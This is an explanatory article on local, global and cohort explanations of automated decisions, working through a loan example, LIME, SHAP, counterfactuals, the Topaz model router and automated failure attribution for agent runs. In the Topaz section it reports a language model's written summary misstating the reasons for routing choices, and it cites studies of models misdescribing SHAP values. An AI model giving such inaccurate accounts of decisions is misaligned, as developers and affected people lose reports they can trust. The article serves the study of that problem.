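# Local and global explanations of automated decision systems

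## What are local and global explanations?

An automated decision system is software that makes or recommends decisions, such as a bank's credit-scoring model or an AI agent that chooses its own steps. A local explanation explains why the system made one particular decision. A global explanation explains how it decides across all the cases it handles. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) follows the distinction now usual in explainable AI, the field that tries to make these systems understandable to people. It describes global techniques as aiming to explain a model's overall decision logic, and local techniques as aiming to explain its output for a single input or a small neighbourhood around it.

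A decision here is one output for one case, such as the refusal of a loan. Its rationale is the set of reasons stated for it, in words or numbers. Its trace is the recorded sequence of steps, intermediate values and outputs behind it. The rationale may not match the trace, because it can omit or misstate what the software did. A policy is the rule, written or learned, that a system uses to turn situations into decisions. A strategy summary is a global explanation that states or shows the pattern behind many decisions. Larger tasks often run as a workflow, a series of steps each handled by a model, a tool or a person, and each step has its own decisions to explain.

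### A loan example

Suppose a lender's program reads each applicant's yearly income and debt-to-income ratio, which is the share of income that goes on debt payments. The program approves a loan if income is at least £25,000 and the ratio is at most 40%. Three people apply.

| Applicant | Income | Debt-to-income ratio | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams | £40,000 | 50% | Refused |
| Brown | £20,000 | 20% | Refused |
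| Clarke | £35,000 | 30% | Approved |

The local explanation for Adams is that half her income goes on debt and the limit is 40%. This is true, and it is all she needs to understand her refusal. But someone who read only her explanation could not tell that the program also uses income on its own, the reason for Brown's refusal.

The global explanation is the rule with both its conditions. Anyone who has the rule and Adams's two numbers can work out her local explanation. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021) calls this step from global to local straightforward, which is true provided the global explanation is exact. But most global explanations of complex models are approximations, and *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that explanations of single cases derived from them may be inaccurate.

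A cohort explanation falls between the two and holds for a defined group of cases. For example, the debt ratio alone decides the outcome for applicants who earn £25,000 or more. This explanation covers Adams and Clarke but not Brown, who earns less and would be refused the loan even with no debts. Usage varies somewhat. *ReasonX* (2026) describes research on a narrower kind of group, made up of similar cases that also received the same prediction. Adams and Clarke would not be grouped together in that sense because their predictions differed.

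The method in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (2019) starts with the whole data set and keeps only the cases that resemble a target case on one feature, then on two, and so on, so a cohort can shrink from everyone to one person. If Adams is the target, the cohort starts with all three applicants, and the approval rate is one in three. Keeping only applicants with an income within £10,000 of hers leaves Adams and Clarke, and the rate is one in two. If the ratio must also be within ten percentage points of hers, only Adams is left, and the rate is zero. Global turns into local at no natural point in this process, which is why *Interpretability of machine learning based prediction models in healthcare* (2020) allows cohort explanations to count as either. They are global if one treats the group as a population of its own, and local if one collects explanations of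 its individual members.

### Audience, detail and timing

The scope of an explanation, which can be one case or all of them, is easily confused with its audience. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (Calderon and Reichart, 2024), a survey of explanation methods for language software, treats the two separately. They are somewhat related, since a physician with one patient mostly wants a local explanation, while a scientist looking for a general pattern mostly wants a global one. But developers use both, depending on whether they are investigating an odd case or improving a component, so the audience alone does not determine the scope.

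Level of detail doesn't determine whether an explanation is local or global. "Your debts are too high" is a local explanation of Adams's refusal, and so is a full trace of every comparison the program ran. The lender's global rule fits in a sentence, while a global explanation of another system might fill a book. Either kind of explanation can also be given in different terms. Calderon and Reichart point out that for software that reads long texts, a score for every word may overwhelm a reader, and scores for a few concepts may be easier to take in. Both types of score can be given for a single text, though Calderon and Reichart find that concepts are better suited to global explanations.

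The scope of an explanation can also be confused with when it is produced. Some systems are intrinsically interpretable, which means that the model is simple enough to read or produces its explanation as part of deciding. Post-hoc methods explain a finished model from outside. The lender's rule is intrinsically interpretable and gives both global and local explanations. Post-hoc explanations can also be global or local. Fossemò and colleagues trained neural networks on people's preferences among recipes, then approximated the networks with sets of readable logical rules. In some experiments the rules approximated the whole network, and in others they approximated its behaviour around particular cases.

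### The main tools

Many local methods produce attributions, numbers that say how much each input feature contributed to one decision. The best known is LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). LIME makes many altered copies of a case, such as a text with some words removed, and runs the model on each. It then fits a weighted sum of a handful of features to the results, counting copies close to the original more heavily. Formally, it looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where f is the model under study, L is the mismatch between f and g weighted by closeness π, and Ω is the complexity of g. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. For Adams, the copies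 would be applications with figures near hers. Small changes to her income would never alter the outcome, but a fall in her ratio to 40% would, so nearly all the weight would go to the ratio. If a model behaves very irregularly even near the case, no simple sum will fit it, so *Why Should I Trust You?* suggests showing users an estimate of the fit.

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), introduced by Lundberg and Lee (2017) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, starts from the average output over a reference population and divides the difference between that average and the actual output among the features. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, and the three applicants are the population, the average is 1/3. If Adams's income is revealed first, the expected output rises to 2/3, because her income passes and two of the three applicants have an acceptable ratio.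 Her ratio then lowers it to 0. If her ratio is revealed first, the expected output falls from 1/3 to 0, and her income changes nothing. SHAP averages each feature's effect over the two orderings, which gives income +1/6 and the ratio −1/2, and 1/3 + 1/6 − 1/2 = 0, her refusal. Lundberg and Lee prove that only one set of additive attributions sums exactly to the output, gives nothing to absent features, and never lowers a feature's score when a change to the model leaves its contribution the same or larger. The scores still depend on choices made in the calculation. This one treats income and the ratio as independent, though income is the denominator of the ratio. It also credits income with helping Adams because it compares her with the whole population, whereas LIME would compare her with applications much like her own and give income almost no weight.

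Neither set of numbers shows how far it applies to other cases. LIME may give the word "not" a positive weight in a review that contains "not bad", and a reader may wrongly expect the same in a review that contains "not good". *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) replaced the numbers with rules that determine a decision. An anchor is a set of conditions that, when met, almost always keeps the output the same however the other features change. Its precision is the share of altered cases meeting the conditions that keep the same output (the paper required 95%), and its coverage is the share of all cases that meet them. "Ratio above 40%" is an anchor for Adams's refusal, with perfect precision and a coverage of one applicant in three. For a model trained on real loans from the website Lending Club, a FICO score (an American credit score) of 649 or less was enough to determine that the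 model would predict a bad loan. In the example for a middling score, the anchor also needed the size of the loan.

A counterfactual explanation instead gives a change that would have altered the decision. For example, if Adams's ratio had been 40%, the program would have approved her loan. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed these explanations for people affected by automated decisions. In the paper's example, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. The ideal counterfactual is the smallest change that gives the other result with all other variables constant, but the paper adds that several different counterfactuals may help a person more than the nearest one alone, since some things are easier to change than others. A counterfactual can be produced without understanding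 how the model works internally. It also leaves out most of the policy, so Adams's explanation doesn't reveal the income floor.

The usual post-hoc way to explain a complex model globally is to build a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one and that people can read, such as a decision tree fitted to the outputs of a neural network. LIME's weighted sum is also a surrogate, but only for the surroundings of one case. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) warns that in engineering the term means a fast stand-in for a slow simulation, which is often no easier to read. The anchors paper objects to global surrogates because a simple model cannot fully capture a complex one and readers cannot see where the imitation fails.

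### Faithfulness and fidelity

An explanation's fidelity is the share of cases in which it correctly predicts the system's decision. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that actually produced the decision. An explanation with high fidelity can still name none of those factors.

Suppose an analyst without access to the lender's rule builds a surrogate from 1,000 past applications. The surrogate approves people with more than £2,000 in savings and refuses the rest. People with low incomes or heavy debts rarely have savings, so the surrogate matches the program in 950 cases, a fidelity of 95%, even though the program never reads savings. If Adams trusts the surrogate and puts £2,000 aside instead of paying down her debts, the program will refuse her again. Someone could discover the error by changing only the savings figure on an application and running the program again, because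 the decision would stay the same. Calderon and Reichart argue for this kind of causal check in general because a plausible but unfaithful explanation can lead people to make harmful decisions.

Researchers do not consistently distinguish faithfulness from fidelity. When Ribeiro and colleagues call LIME "locally faithful", they mean that the simple model behaves like the complex one near the case being explained, which is closer to fidelity.

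### Origins of the distinction

The distinction between local and global explanations predates the recent success of machine learning. In the 1970s researchers built MYCIN, a program that used hand-written if-then rules to diagnose infections and recommend drugs. Whenever it requested a fact, the physician could type WHY. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which MYCIN prompts the physician to say whether an infection began in hospital. In response to WHY, MYCIN replied that the answer would help determine the category of the organism, then listed three facts already established and the rule that needed the fourth. Typing WHY again moved the explanation up to the next goal, and typing HOW moved it down to the evidence. MYCIN produced these replies from a stored record of goals and rules, an early trace. They were local explanations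 of single steps, but MYCIN could also give limited global explanations. A user who asked how it recognised a certain bacterium got a list of the features that most of the relevant rules had in common.

MYCIN could not explain its diagnostic strategy. Clancey (1982) discovered this when he tried to teach medical students from its rules, as he describes in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*. The program always established that a patient had meningitis before it considered whether the meningitis was bacterial, but the reason (go from the general to the specific) was only implicit in the order of the rules' clauses. Its successor, NEOMYCIN, represented the diagnostic strategy in 74 separate rules that did not mention medicine. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) illustrates the difference with a question about whether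 a patient takes any medication. An ordinary explanation of why the program asks this is that it needs to find out about penicillin. A strategic explanation adds that the program asks a general question before a specific one when possible, a principle that applies well beyond this question.

Models that learn from data have no hand-written rules that could serve as explanations, so other methods were needed. Methods for explaining individual predictions existed by 2008, but LIME made the practice common. Carrillo and colleagues counted 3,236 citations of the LIME paper by June 2020, against 503 for a comparable method from 2010. LIME appealed partly because it exposed faults that did not show up in test scores. In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier sorted newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism with 94% accuracy, but LIME showed that it relied on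 words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME, distinguished trust in a prediction from trust in a model. To help people decide whether to trust a model, they offered a selection of representative cases with their explanations, which is a global view assembled from local ones. Calderon and Reichart analysed about 2,000 papers and found that LIME and SHAP were also popular outside natural language processing, which they attributed largely to easy-to-use software.

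## What does each kind show about the same system?

A workflow that uses several language models needs a router, which assigns each step to a model. *Explainable Model Routing for Agentic Workflows* (Okamoto, Erol and Riedl, 2026) describes a router named Topaz that records a trace of its choices, which a language model then turns into a written explanation. The researchers argue that developers who see only the choices cannot tell a sensible saving from a failure caused by a tight budget.

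The paper's example is a six-step customer-support workflow. Topaz can assign each step to Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick or Mistral Small 3.1. These models and their prices date from February 2026 and are no longer current. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, for example, advertises a later model at a lower price than Opus 4.5's. The arithmetic would work the same way with newer models.

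| Step | Skills required | Complexity | Quality sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket Classification | Summarisation 50%, instructions 40%, logic 10% | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Knowledge Base Search | Tool use 40%, instructions 30%, summarisation 30% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Technical Diagnosis | Logic 40%, tool use 30%, summarisation 20%, instructions 10% | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Refund Calculation | Mathematics 40%, logic 40%, instructions 20% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
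| Response Drafting | Writing 60%, instructions 40% | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Escalation Summary | Summarisation 50%, writing 20%, instructions 20%, logic 10% | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Complexity is how hard a step is compared with the other five. Quality sensitivity is how much it matters to do the step well rather than cheaply. Another language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, assigned these figures after reading descriptions of the steps. Developers can change the quality sensitivities.

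### How Topaz scores a model

Topaz starts from a score between 0 and 1 for each model on each of eight skills. A model's score for logic, for instance, is a weighted average of its results on the public benchmarks that test logic, with each result divided by the best that any model achieved. Topaz then calculates a skill match score, M, for each model on each step:

M = Σ R × min(1, 0.2C / kR)

The sum runs over the skills the step requires. R is the skill's share of the requirements, C is the model's score for the skill, and k is the complexity of the step. A model that has enough of a skill earns the whole share R and gets no credit for surplus. Okamoto and colleagues included the calibration factor because most models would otherwise have had a perfect score on most steps. They chose its value of 0.2 by hand after trying nine values.

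The cost penalty, P, is 0 for the cheapest model on a step and 1 for the most expensive, with the others in proportion between them. The developer sets one cost sensitivity, c, for the whole workflow, from 0 (ignore cost) to 1 (minimise it). With q as the step's quality sensitivity, the objective is:

S = q × max(1 − c, 0.01) × M − c × max(1 − q, 0.01) × P

The model with the highest S gets the step. Because of the two floors of 0.01, quality still counts a little when c is 1, and cost still counts a little when the step's quality sensitivity is 1 and c is above 0.

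### One decision

At a cost sensitivity of 0, Topaz assigned Technical Diagnosis to Claude. The cost term disappears at this setting and q is 1.00, so S equals M, and the decision depends on four skills.

| Contribution to M | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.203 | 0.208 |
| Tool use | 0.208 | 0.201 |
| Summarisation | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| Following instructions | 0.100 | 0.100 |
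| Total | 0.711 | 0.709 |

Both models are good enough at summarising and following instructions to earn the full shares. For tool use, Claude scores about 0.99 and Gemini 0.95, while for logic Claude scores about 0.96 and Gemini 0.99. Multiplying each of these scores by 0.2/0.95 gives the contributions in the table. The local explanation is that Claude won because its advantage in tool use slightly outweighed its disadvantage in logic. If Claude's tool-use score had been about 0.01 lower, Gemini would have won.

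The calculation also shows that logic and tool use count equally here, although logic makes up 40% of the step and tool use 30%. A developer would not guess this from the list of requirements. When a model falls short of the full requirement for a skill, R cancels out of the formula, and the skill contributes 0.2C/k. This is a property of the whole policy, and a developer could find it by examining one decision closely enough, but not by reading only the totals.

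A counterfactual shows what would have changed the outcome of the same step. At a cost sensitivity of 1, Topaz gave Technical Diagnosis to Gemini. With a quality sensitivity of 0.95 instead of 1.00, it would have chosen Mistral, the cheapest model. This change lowers the weight on quality only from 0.0100 to 0.0095, but raises the weight on cost from 0.01 to 0.05. Gemini has a match of 0.709 and a penalty of 0.144, so its S drops from about 0.006 to just below zero. Mistral has no penalty, so its S stays positive.

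This shows the developer how to change the assignment, but not that the same mechanism operates elsewhere. Refund Calculation has a quality sensitivity of 0.95, and Topaz assigned it to Mistral at this setting. Raising the sensitivity to 1.00 would have moved that step to Gemini.

A local explanation can report a decision faithfully and still repeat an error in the system's data. The counterfactual here also depends on a price that appears to be wrong. The paper lists Claude Opus 4.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens (tokens are chunks of text that models process), as does Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*. But the penalties in the trace fit prices of $15 and $75, which Anthropic's *Claude 4* gives for the older Claude Opus 4. The penalty compares each model's price with the highest one, so an inflated price for Claude makes Gemini look cheap. At the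 listed prices, Gemini's penalty on Technical Diagnosis would be 0.436, and Mistral would get the step at a cost sensitivity of 1 even with a quality sensitivity of 1.00.

### All the decisions together

A manager who has to choose the cost sensitivity needs to know what each setting costs and how much it lowers quality. The manager can calculate the cost from the paper's token estimates and listed prices. Technical Diagnosis, for example, uses about 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, so 1,000 runs cost $22.50 with Claude and $10 with Gemini. To measure quality, the manager can multiply each step's match by its quality sensitivity and add the six results, which gives a total of at most 4.45.

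| Cost sensitivity | Classification | Search | Diagnosis | Refund | Drafting | Summary | Cost per 1,000 runs | Quality-weighted match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gemini | Claude | Claude | Gemini | Gemini | Gemini | $73 | 3.57 |
| 0.05 | Mistral | Gemini | Claude | Gemini | Gemini | Mistral | $49 | 3.56 |
| 0.5 | Mistral | Gemini | Gemini | Gemini | Gemini | Mistral | $36 | 3.56 |
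| 0.95 | Mistral | Mistral | Gemini | Gemini | Mistral | Mistral | $16 | 3.36 |
| 1 | Mistral | Mistral | Gemini | Mistral | Mistral | Mistral | $11 | 3.14 |

Moving from 0 to 0.5 halves the cost and lowers the match by only 0.01. About $10 of the saving comes from giving Ticket Classification and Escalation Summary to Mistral, which doesn't lower the match because Mistral has a perfect score on both steps.

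Moving from 0.5 to 1 saves another $25 but loses 0.42. More than half of that loss comes from Refund Calculation, where switching from Gemini to Mistral saves less than $5. A manager who saw this would probably prefer 0.95, where Topaz keeps Gemini for refunds.

No single rationale contains any of this. "Mistral got Refund Calculation because cost mattered most" is true at a cost sensitivity of 1, but it doesn't show that this was the workflow's worst trade-off between cost and quality. The totals don't explain why Claude lost Technical Diagnosis at 0.5, and only a breakdown by step shows that quality falls most for refunds at 1. Adding up the six steps also assumes that a better-written reply can make up for a worse refund calculation, which a manager may not accept.

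Okamoto and colleagues write that, at all three settings in their main comparison (0, 0.5 and 1), the explanations let developers verify that savings come from "capability saturation rather than hidden quality loss". Saturation means a cheaper model already has all the skill a step needs. The table supports this for most of the move from 0 to 0.5, but not at 1, where the match on Refund Calculation falls from about 0.70 to 0.46.

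The wrong price affects these results too. The costs above are based on the listed prices and the paper's assignments. If Topaz had used the listed prices to make the assignments, it would have given Knowledge Base Search to Mistral at a cost sensitivity of 0.5, and 1,000 runs would have cost about $23 instead of $36. The match would have been about 0.09 lower.

The match is also only a prediction, based on benchmark results and a language model's estimate of which skills each step needs. The case study does not measure whether any model diagnosed a fault or calculated a refund correctly. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) gives reason to be cautious about such predictions. It compared methods for routing among 33 models on more than 400,000 instances from 21 datasets. Most methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.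 The main problem was that routers often failed to pick a model that could have answered correctly. A difference of 0.002 in predicted match is therefore very weak evidence that Claude would diagnose faults better than Gemini.

### Topaz's own explanation

For each setting, Topaz also writes a short summary of all six assignments. This is a simple strategy summary, though it covers only one workflow at one cost sensitivity. Okamoto and colleagues argue that explanations derived from traces reflect the actual decision logic. The trace does reflect it, since it contains the numbers that determined each choice. The prose explanation may not, but readers can check it against the trace.

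At a cost sensitivity of 0, the summary attributes the choice of Claude for Technical Diagnosis and Knowledge Base Search to its "superior logical reasoning and tool-use capabilities". The part about tool use is right, but Gemini has the higher logic score, so logic counted against Claude on Technical Diagnosis. Logic had no effect on the choice for Knowledge Base Search, which does not require it.

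The summary also describes Technical Diagnosis and Knowledge Base Search as the two most complex steps. Technical Diagnosis does rank first, but Knowledge Base Search ranks fourth of six, behind Refund Calculation and Response Drafting.

According to the summary, Gemini got Ticket Classification and Escalation Summary because it fully met their requirements. That is true, but it doesn't explain the choice, because all five models fully met them, with a match of 1.00 on both steps. Gemini won on a tie-break.

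The summary may mislead most by omitting how small Claude's margin over Gemini was, at 0.002 on Technical Diagnosis and 0.007 on Knowledge Base Search. A developer who reads that Claude is "superior" might reasonably expect a cheaper model to do noticeably worse. The summary could not include these figures, because the prompt forbids raw numbers and calls for the intuition behind the decisions in three or four sentences. The prompt also requires the summary to identify the skills the chosen model excels at, but the accompanying log, as the paper describes it, contains match scores, penalties and totals, with no breakdown by skill. If that description is complete, the language model's account of which skills decided the choice had no basis in the log.

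Crediting Claude's logic turns a factor that counted against the choice into a reason for it. Other systems that turn numbers into prose make the same kind of mistake. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) gave five language models the SHAP values behind unfavourable decisions about loans, promotions, schooling and law-school admission, and asked them to write explanations for the people affected. In 86% of the cases where an explanation got the direction of a feature's influence wrong, it presented something in the person's favour as a reason for the unfavourable decision.

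Van den Bulck and colleagues trace some of these errors to the writing model's expectations. In the data on promotions, one to five years of work experience always counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini described it as counting against them in 37 of 39 cases, on the grounds that longer experience suggests commitment. The stronger models made far fewer errors. Claude Sonnet 4.6 misdescribed 3% of favourable features, while the two smallest models misdescribed more than half.

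Checking written explanations against the numbers they describe also reduces errors. In *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*, He and Martens (2026) had a language model extract each feature's rank, direction and value from a written explanation. A simple program compared these with the original SHAP table, and any mismatches went back to the writer for correction. In the best configuration, which used Claude Sonnet 4.5, unfaithful explanations fell from 30 to 3 in 100.

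If the log had also recorded each skill's contribution, a similar check on Topaz could have caught the claim about logic. It would not have restored the missing margins, because such a check only tests what the explanation states. It would also have missed the wrong price, because that error is in the trace. Okamoto and colleagues did not test their explanations on users, so there is no evidence yet of how often such a summary would mislead a developer.

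### When the steps share a budget

In the calculations so far, Topaz scored each step separately. The scores were not wholly independent, because Gemini 3.0 Flash rated each step's complexity relative to the others, but once those ratings were fixed, changing one step's quality sensitivity could not affect another step's assignment. Topaz has a second mode in which this is no longer true. The developer sets a budget, B, for 1,000 runs, and Topaz looks for the set of assignments that solves:

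maximise Σ qM, subject to Σ cost ≤ B

Both sums cover all six steps. Money spent on one step is no longer available for the others, so the assignment for each step depends partly on the other steps.

Suppose the budget is $12 and Topaz uses the listed prices. The best plan gives Technical Diagnosis to Gemini, Refund Calculation to Llama, and the other four steps to Mistral, for a total of $11.36. If the developer then lowers the quality sensitivity of Technical Diagnosis from 1.00 to 0.90, Technical Diagnosis goes to Llama and Refund Calculation goes to Gemini. The requirements and quality sensitivity of Refund Calculation are still the same, as are the prices of the models that could do it, so a rationale that mentioned only those facts could not explain why its model changed.

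The paper's written explanations for this mode do mention the budget. At $50, Topaz assigns Technical Diagnosis to Gemini, and the stated reason is that Claude would have exceeded the budget. This is correct at the price Topaz seems to have used, but at the listed price, switching that step to Claude would bring the total to $48.54, within the budget. At $100, Topaz switches the step to Claude, and the paper describes the gain in match as meaningful, though it is the same 0.002 as before.

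Putting a price on the shared resource can make such explanations local again. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) does this to divide a limited amount of computation among many questions. Each question gets the amount that maximises its expected accuracy minus λ times the cost, where λ is a unit price common to all the questions. Once λ is known, one can work out the best choice for each question separately. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) derives a single price of this kind for routers with a budget in dollars. In Topaz, each step would choose the model with the highest qM − λ × cost. A rationale could then state that a better model was not worth its cost at the current λ, where λ reflects the demands of all the other steps.

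This works only approximately when every run of a step must use the same model, as in Topaz. In the $12 plan, upgrading Technical Diagnosis from Llama to Gemini costs $9.40. The same upgrade for Refund Calculation would add nearly as much quality-weighted match for $4.50. Any λ low enough to justify the first upgrade would also justify the second, but the budget cannot cover both. So no single price λ explains the plan, and a complete rationale for giving Refund Calculation to Llama must include the fact that upgrading Technical Diagnosis left too little money to upgrade both. If Topaz could split a step's runs between models, a better plan would use Gemini for every refund calculation and, with the remaining money, for about 59% of the diagnoses.

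## What does a developer need to diagnose a failure?

A developer usually learns of a fault from one wrong output, so a local explanation is the obvious place to start. The developer has to reproduce the failure, find the feature or step that caused it, find other cases with the same cause, change the system, and check that the change has not broken anything else. Local explanations are the main tool in the first two stages. The later stages depend on cohort and global explanations, and on ordinary testing.

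Early research on debugging concentrated on local explanations. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2021), in *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models*, reviewed 15 studies in which people used explanations to find and fix faults in language software. Ten studies used only local explanations, two used only global ones, and three used both. None used cohort explanations. The survey covers an earlier generation of software, and only two studies worked with pretrained language models. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that local explanations dominated because a global explanation of a complex model can hardly be both detailed and readable. However, somebody has to inspect local explanations one at a time.

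### Reproducing the failure

A developer can reproduce a classifier's wrong prediction with the same input and the same version of the model. A Topaz routing decision is also easy to reproduce, since a formula and a few stored numbers determine it, but the behavior of most agents is harder to reproduce.

*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which several agents had to count the films that two rankings had in common. They answered five, but the correct number was six. An agent named WebSurfer retrieved a ranking table at step 12, another named Assistant compared the two rankings at step 16, and the count came at step 19. If a developer ran the task again, WebSurfer might find a different page, or Assistant might compare the rankings correctly. The failure would then disappear without anyone knowing why it had happened.

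*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) recommends restoring the exact state of a failed run at an intermediate point and letting the same agent continue from there. To show that something in the history caused the failure, the developer restores the same state, changes only that part of the history, and lets the agent continue again.

To diagnose a failure, a developer needs a fuller record than the messages between agents. *From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists what should accompany an agent's trace, including the inputs and results of each tool, the documents the agent retrieved, and the changes to its memory and plans. These records all concern a single run, so the explanation at this stage is entirely local.

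### Finding the deciding feature

When the failure is a single prediction, an attribution can suggest which feature decided it. One common fault is a spurious correlation, where a model relies on something that predicts the answer in its training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations reveal this fault. They added a hospital tag to hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained models to estimate bone age from the altered images. The models learned to rely on the tag. The researchers also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background, and repeated the tests on knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

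When an X-ray contained the tag, the attribution methods usually highlighted it. On the bone-age task, their output had a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 with an ideal map that marked only the tag, where 1 means identical. But the methods also tended to highlight the tag when the model did not use it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61. None reliably showed when the model relied on the blurred background.

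The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who saw only the predictions of a faulty model gave it a median rating of 4. Each of the three types of explanation lowered the median to 3, which is still not a rejection. It fell to 2 only for people who had received a warning about possible spurious signals and saw scores for named concepts, one of which was the signal itself.

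These were image classifiers from 2022, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) challenged the finding. It proposed a different way to compare explanation methods when the user does not know the signal, and argued that some of these methods may be effective.

A developer who starts from a failure has an advantage over Adebayo's uninformed participants, because the failing input probably contains whatever triggered the error. The paper recommends computing attributions for inputs that contain the suspected signal. A local explanation can therefore support a suspicion about a visible feature, but it is much less useful for discovering a fault nobody suspects.

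### Finding the deciding step

A traditional program often stops with an error where it fails, but *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can make a bad decision and keep running, with consequences that appear only many steps later.

Chaduvula and colleagues explain why attributions for a single prediction do not locate such a fault. SHAP and LIME relate one output to one fixed input, but a run is a sequence of states, actions and observations, (s₀, a₀, o₀, s₁, a₁, o₁, …), and its success depends on the whole sequence. In the film example, an attribution for the final answer might highlight the comparison made at step 16, and one for step 16 might highlight rows of the table from step 12. Both attributions could be faithful without showing which step was wrong.

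To find where the mistake happened, the developer has to compare the table with what Assistant took from it. The table put *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic ranking and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. Assistant left out *Demon Slayer* and included *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten, so the mistake was at step 16.

*From Features to Actions* does not test attributions on the individual steps of a run, so this part of its case rests on argument. Deng and colleagues' experiments with their method, DeFA, provide some support. DeFA uses a language model to map which steps used content from earlier ones, trace how errors spread along those links, and then choose the decisive step. When the researchers withheld the links that showed errors spreading but kept the same candidate steps and their text, the model chose the right step in 40.2% of runs, down from 52.7%.

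### How accurate is automated failure attribution?

DeFA performs automated failure attribution: it uses the log of a failed run to identify the responsible agent and the decisive step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defined the task and introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from failures of 127 multi-agent systems. The paper defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have made the run succeed, so the attribution is a counterfactual explanation of one run.

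Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the failures and were unsure about 15–30% of their labels. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures allow several valid attributions, so a method may lose marks for a reasonable answer. The decisive step can also differ from what *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls the origin, the earliest step at which the run went off course in a way that led to the failure.

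*Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026, avoids most of this uncertainty by creating its failures. The researchers replayed the beginning of a successful run exactly, then injected an error at a chosen step. This gave them 12,326 failed runs with known faults.

The table compares the best results in the paper that introduced Who&When with some of the strongest from 2026. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduced DuoTrace, which filters a log before another method, such as CORRECT, analyzes it. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to rank the steps of a run by their wording. They also tested it on TraceElephant, a benchmark of natural failures from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

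| Benchmark | Failures | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | Best in the original paper | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When | Natural | CORRECT with DuoTrace | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| Who&When | Natural | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text runs | Injected | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| Who&When Pro, all text runs | Injected | RecordRoute | – | 90.9% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | RecordRoute | – | 27.1% |

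Naming the agent that caused a failure is easier than naming the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that one agent may act many times in a run, so a method can pick the wrong step but still name the right agent. A developer who knows only the agent must still search all of its steps.

Progress on Who&When has been fast, but mostly on shorter runs. On runs of 33 to 130 steps, DeFA found the right step only 17.2% of the time. Its advantage is also smaller if the developer plans to read the surrounding steps. DeFA came within three steps of the right step in 71.7% of runs, compared with 68.5% for the same language model when asked to read the whole log and name the step.

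The high scores on injected errors are a poor guide to real debugging. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier on the words that agents used in their reasoning. It processed each step separately, so it could not compare steps. It still found the faulty step in 95% of runs from one system in Who&When Pro and in all 311 runs from another. GPT-4.1, which read the whole log, found it in 58.8% of runs from the second system. The injected errors had evidently left traces in the wording.

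Xu and Gao also trained language models on the labels from the second system, where the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the error. These models were at least 99.7% accurate. When the researchers added plausible reasoning after the error, accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, because the models had learned to depend on where the reasoning stopped.

Like Xu and Gao's classifier, RecordRoute scores each step separately, based on its wording, so its 90.9% may depend heavily on the same traces. But its much lower score on TraceElephant has other possible causes. TraceElephant's runs average 27 steps, compared with six in Who&When Pro, and it had only 218 runs for training and testing combined, compared with 6,257 in Who&When Pro.

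Xu and Gao found a clearer contrast on a third benchmark, AFTraj, which includes both injected and natural failures. A word classifier scored 65.7% on injected errors, compared with 48.1% for GPT-4.1, but 20.0% on natural ones, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. A developer choosing a tool should look at results on natural failures from runs about as long as the ones that need debugging.

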